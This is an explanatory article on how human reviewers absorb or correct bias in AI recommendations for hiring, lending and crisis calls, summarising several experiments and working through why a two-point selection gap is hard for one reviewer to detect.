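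Professionals with money at stake relied on advice much less in an experiment reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). In the experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had already done a paid task, and the professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

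Some of the professionals received no advice, and others saw grades from one of two kinds of statistical model. The "generic" kind used gender and nationality, which the "fair" kind ignored, and it favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the second group which kind of model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Even when one applicant had a much better grade, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. They were no less likely to follow the generic model than the fair one. Without advice, they slightly favoured women. The fair model's advice removed that preference, and the generic model's advice turned it into a preference for men. Reviewers can therefore disagree with a model often and still adopt some of its bias.

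The professionals' own preferences also affected their choices just as much with advice as without it. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule a model.

### Recruiters at work

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) uses records of real recruiting for 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025 at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. A matching model suggests 100 candidates for each vacancy. Recruiters can check this list or skip it, then search a database of more than 180,000 CVs themselves. The study compares the share of available women whom recruiters contacted with the share of available men.

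| Candidates | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|
| The model's top suggestions, if recruiters had contacted them all | 0.70 |
| Contacted from the model's list | 0.79 |
| Contacted after a manual search, list skipped | 0.81 |
| Contacted after a manual search, list checked first | 0.88 |
| All contacted when recruiters checked the list | 0.85 |

Here, recruiters did reduce the gap. They contacted a more balanced group than the model suggested, and the most balanced group came from their own searches after checking the list. The result may differ from the panel experiment because these recruiters read CVs, picked from a long list and looked for more people, rather than approving or rejecting a verdict on each person.

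The comparison has weaknesses, however. Recruiters chose which vacancies to use the list for, often based on how difficult the job seemed, so those vacancies may have differed from the rest. The ratios also compare all available women with all available men, whatever their occupation, so part of the gap may reflect differences in suitability. Jobindex hides names, photos and gender from recruiters, so they are unlikely to have noticed too few women on the list and corrected for it. The model matched CVs with advertisements but did not write recommendations that might have persuaded recruiters.

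A better model could also make people less careful. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each with AI help of varying quality. According to Harvard's D3 research institute, recruiters with the lower-quality AI were less likely to accept its choice automatically. If that holds more widely, reviewers will check least carefully when a model is usually right, and a small bias in such a model would be especially likely to go uncorrected.

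### Designs that reduce reliance

The form of the advice can matter as much as its content. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people to respond to eight invented calls about men in a mental health crisis. Participants could send medical help or, if they thought the man might become violent, call the police. Some saw advice from a language model that the researchers had trained to favour calling the police when the man was Black or Muslim.

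Without advice, neither the clinicians nor the non-experts showed a detectable bias. When the biased model recommended what to do, the clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for Black men as for white men. (If they called the police for 30% of white men, they would call for about 40% of Black men.) The ratio for non-experts was 1.55, so clinical training did not visibly reduce the effect of the biased advice.

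Other participants saw only a flag that the model had detected a risk of violence. When the flags came from the biased model, the clinicians' odds ratio fell to 1.12. Chance could explain that result, but its 95% interval of 0.76 to 1.65 doesn't rule out an effect as large as before. Part of the improvement came from people paying less attention to the model. Non-experts did not detectably follow the flags even when the model was unbiased. An employer could try the same approach by having a model list which requirements a résumé meets instead of recommending an interview, but a result from emergency calls may not hold for résumés.

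Another option is to make people judge before they see the advice, a kind of cognitive forcing that interrupts the habit of accepting an answer. In the 199-person experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), three forcing designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. But such designs also make people less likely to follow correct advice, as *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out.

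Forcing designs don't always reduce bias. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment on psychiatric violence risk in which three of them failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused among 373 participants. It also cites five studies in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. Checking why a model gave an applicant 72 out of 100 may take as long as reading the résumé properly.

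*First Impressions* (2026), a study of shopping, found that AI summaries of customer reviews influenced people more when they read the summaries before the reviews, and often changed nothing when they had already read the reviews. A recruiter who reads the résumé before the model's summary might be similarly hard to sway, though a recruiter with hundreds of applications may not have time to read both.

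Benk and Miller (2026) warn in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* that measuring accuracy alone can miss bias in people's decisions. In their experiment with 290 people, those who received recommendations performed as well as those who used a tool built around weighing hypotheses. But the recommendations led people to require less evidence before deciding, which changed the kinds of mistakes they made. Experts were as susceptible to this effect as novices.

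### Why a reviewer can't see a two-point gap

Even a large bias is easy to miss. In *Michael is better than Mehmet* (2024), 130 people, most of them without hiring experience, saw scores from a simulated algorithm that marked applicants with Turkish names 10% below equally qualified Germans shown on the same page. When asked directly, only 54 said the algorithm favoured Germans. In another group of 130, whose algorithm had no such bias, 15 said the same. Participants did correct some of the unfair scores, but those who changed more scores were no more likely to report a bias. They may have fixed individual mistakes without seeing the pattern.

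A gap of two points is far harder to spot. Suppose a model advances 26% of white applicants and 24% of equally qualified Black applicants. A reviewer who sees 50 of each would expect 13 white and 12 Black applicants to advance. Chance typically moves that difference by about four people, so in more than a third of such batches more Black applicants than white ones would advance. The standard error of the gap is:

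standard error = √(0.26 × 0.74 ÷ 50 + 0.24 × 0.76 ÷ 50) = 0.087, or 8.7 points

By the detection rule used earlier, finding this 2-point gap reliably requires a standard error of about 0.7 points (2 ÷ 2.8), which takes roughly 7,300 applicants from each group. A recruiter who reviews 50 applications a week would need almost six years to see that many, and would also have to keep perfect records while the model stayed unchanged.

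Real applicants also differ in their qualifications, and the reviewer never sees the same person under another name, so each decision may look reasonable on its own. A reviewer who sees only the applicants the model recommended has even less evidence of bias, because a shortlist of 26 white and 24 Black applicants looks balanced.

Reviewers can still shrink a gap they can't see if they make up their own minds. In a simple model, a reviewer adopts the recommendation in a share *a* of cases, chosen regardless of group, and judges the rest independently:

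final gap = a × model's gap + (1 − a) × reviewer's own gap

An unbiased reviewer who adopts 80% of the recommendations reduces a 2-point gap to 1.6 points. If the reviewer's own gap is 4 points in the same direction, the final gap is 2.4 points, so human review widens it.

Reviewers may also overrule the model more readily for some groups than for others. Suppose an unbiased model recommends 50 of 100 applicants from each of two groups, and reviewers accept 10 of the rejected applicants from one group but only 4 from the other. The selection rates become 60% and 54%, a six-point gap that would not appear in an audit of the model. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment research, therefore recommends measuring whether reviewers defer to the system more for some groups. Overrides also do not necessarily improve decisions. The review cites a study of 15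 service-sector firms in which managers who made more exceptions tended to end up with worse hires.

To find such gaps, an employer would have to record the model's recommendation and the reviewer's decision for every applicant, then compare groups across all reviewers. In *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's EU Policy Lab recommends this kind of continuous monitoring and suggests showing reviewers data on their own decisions and possible biases. One recruiter's data would be too noisy to reveal a two-point gap but could reveal a much larger one.
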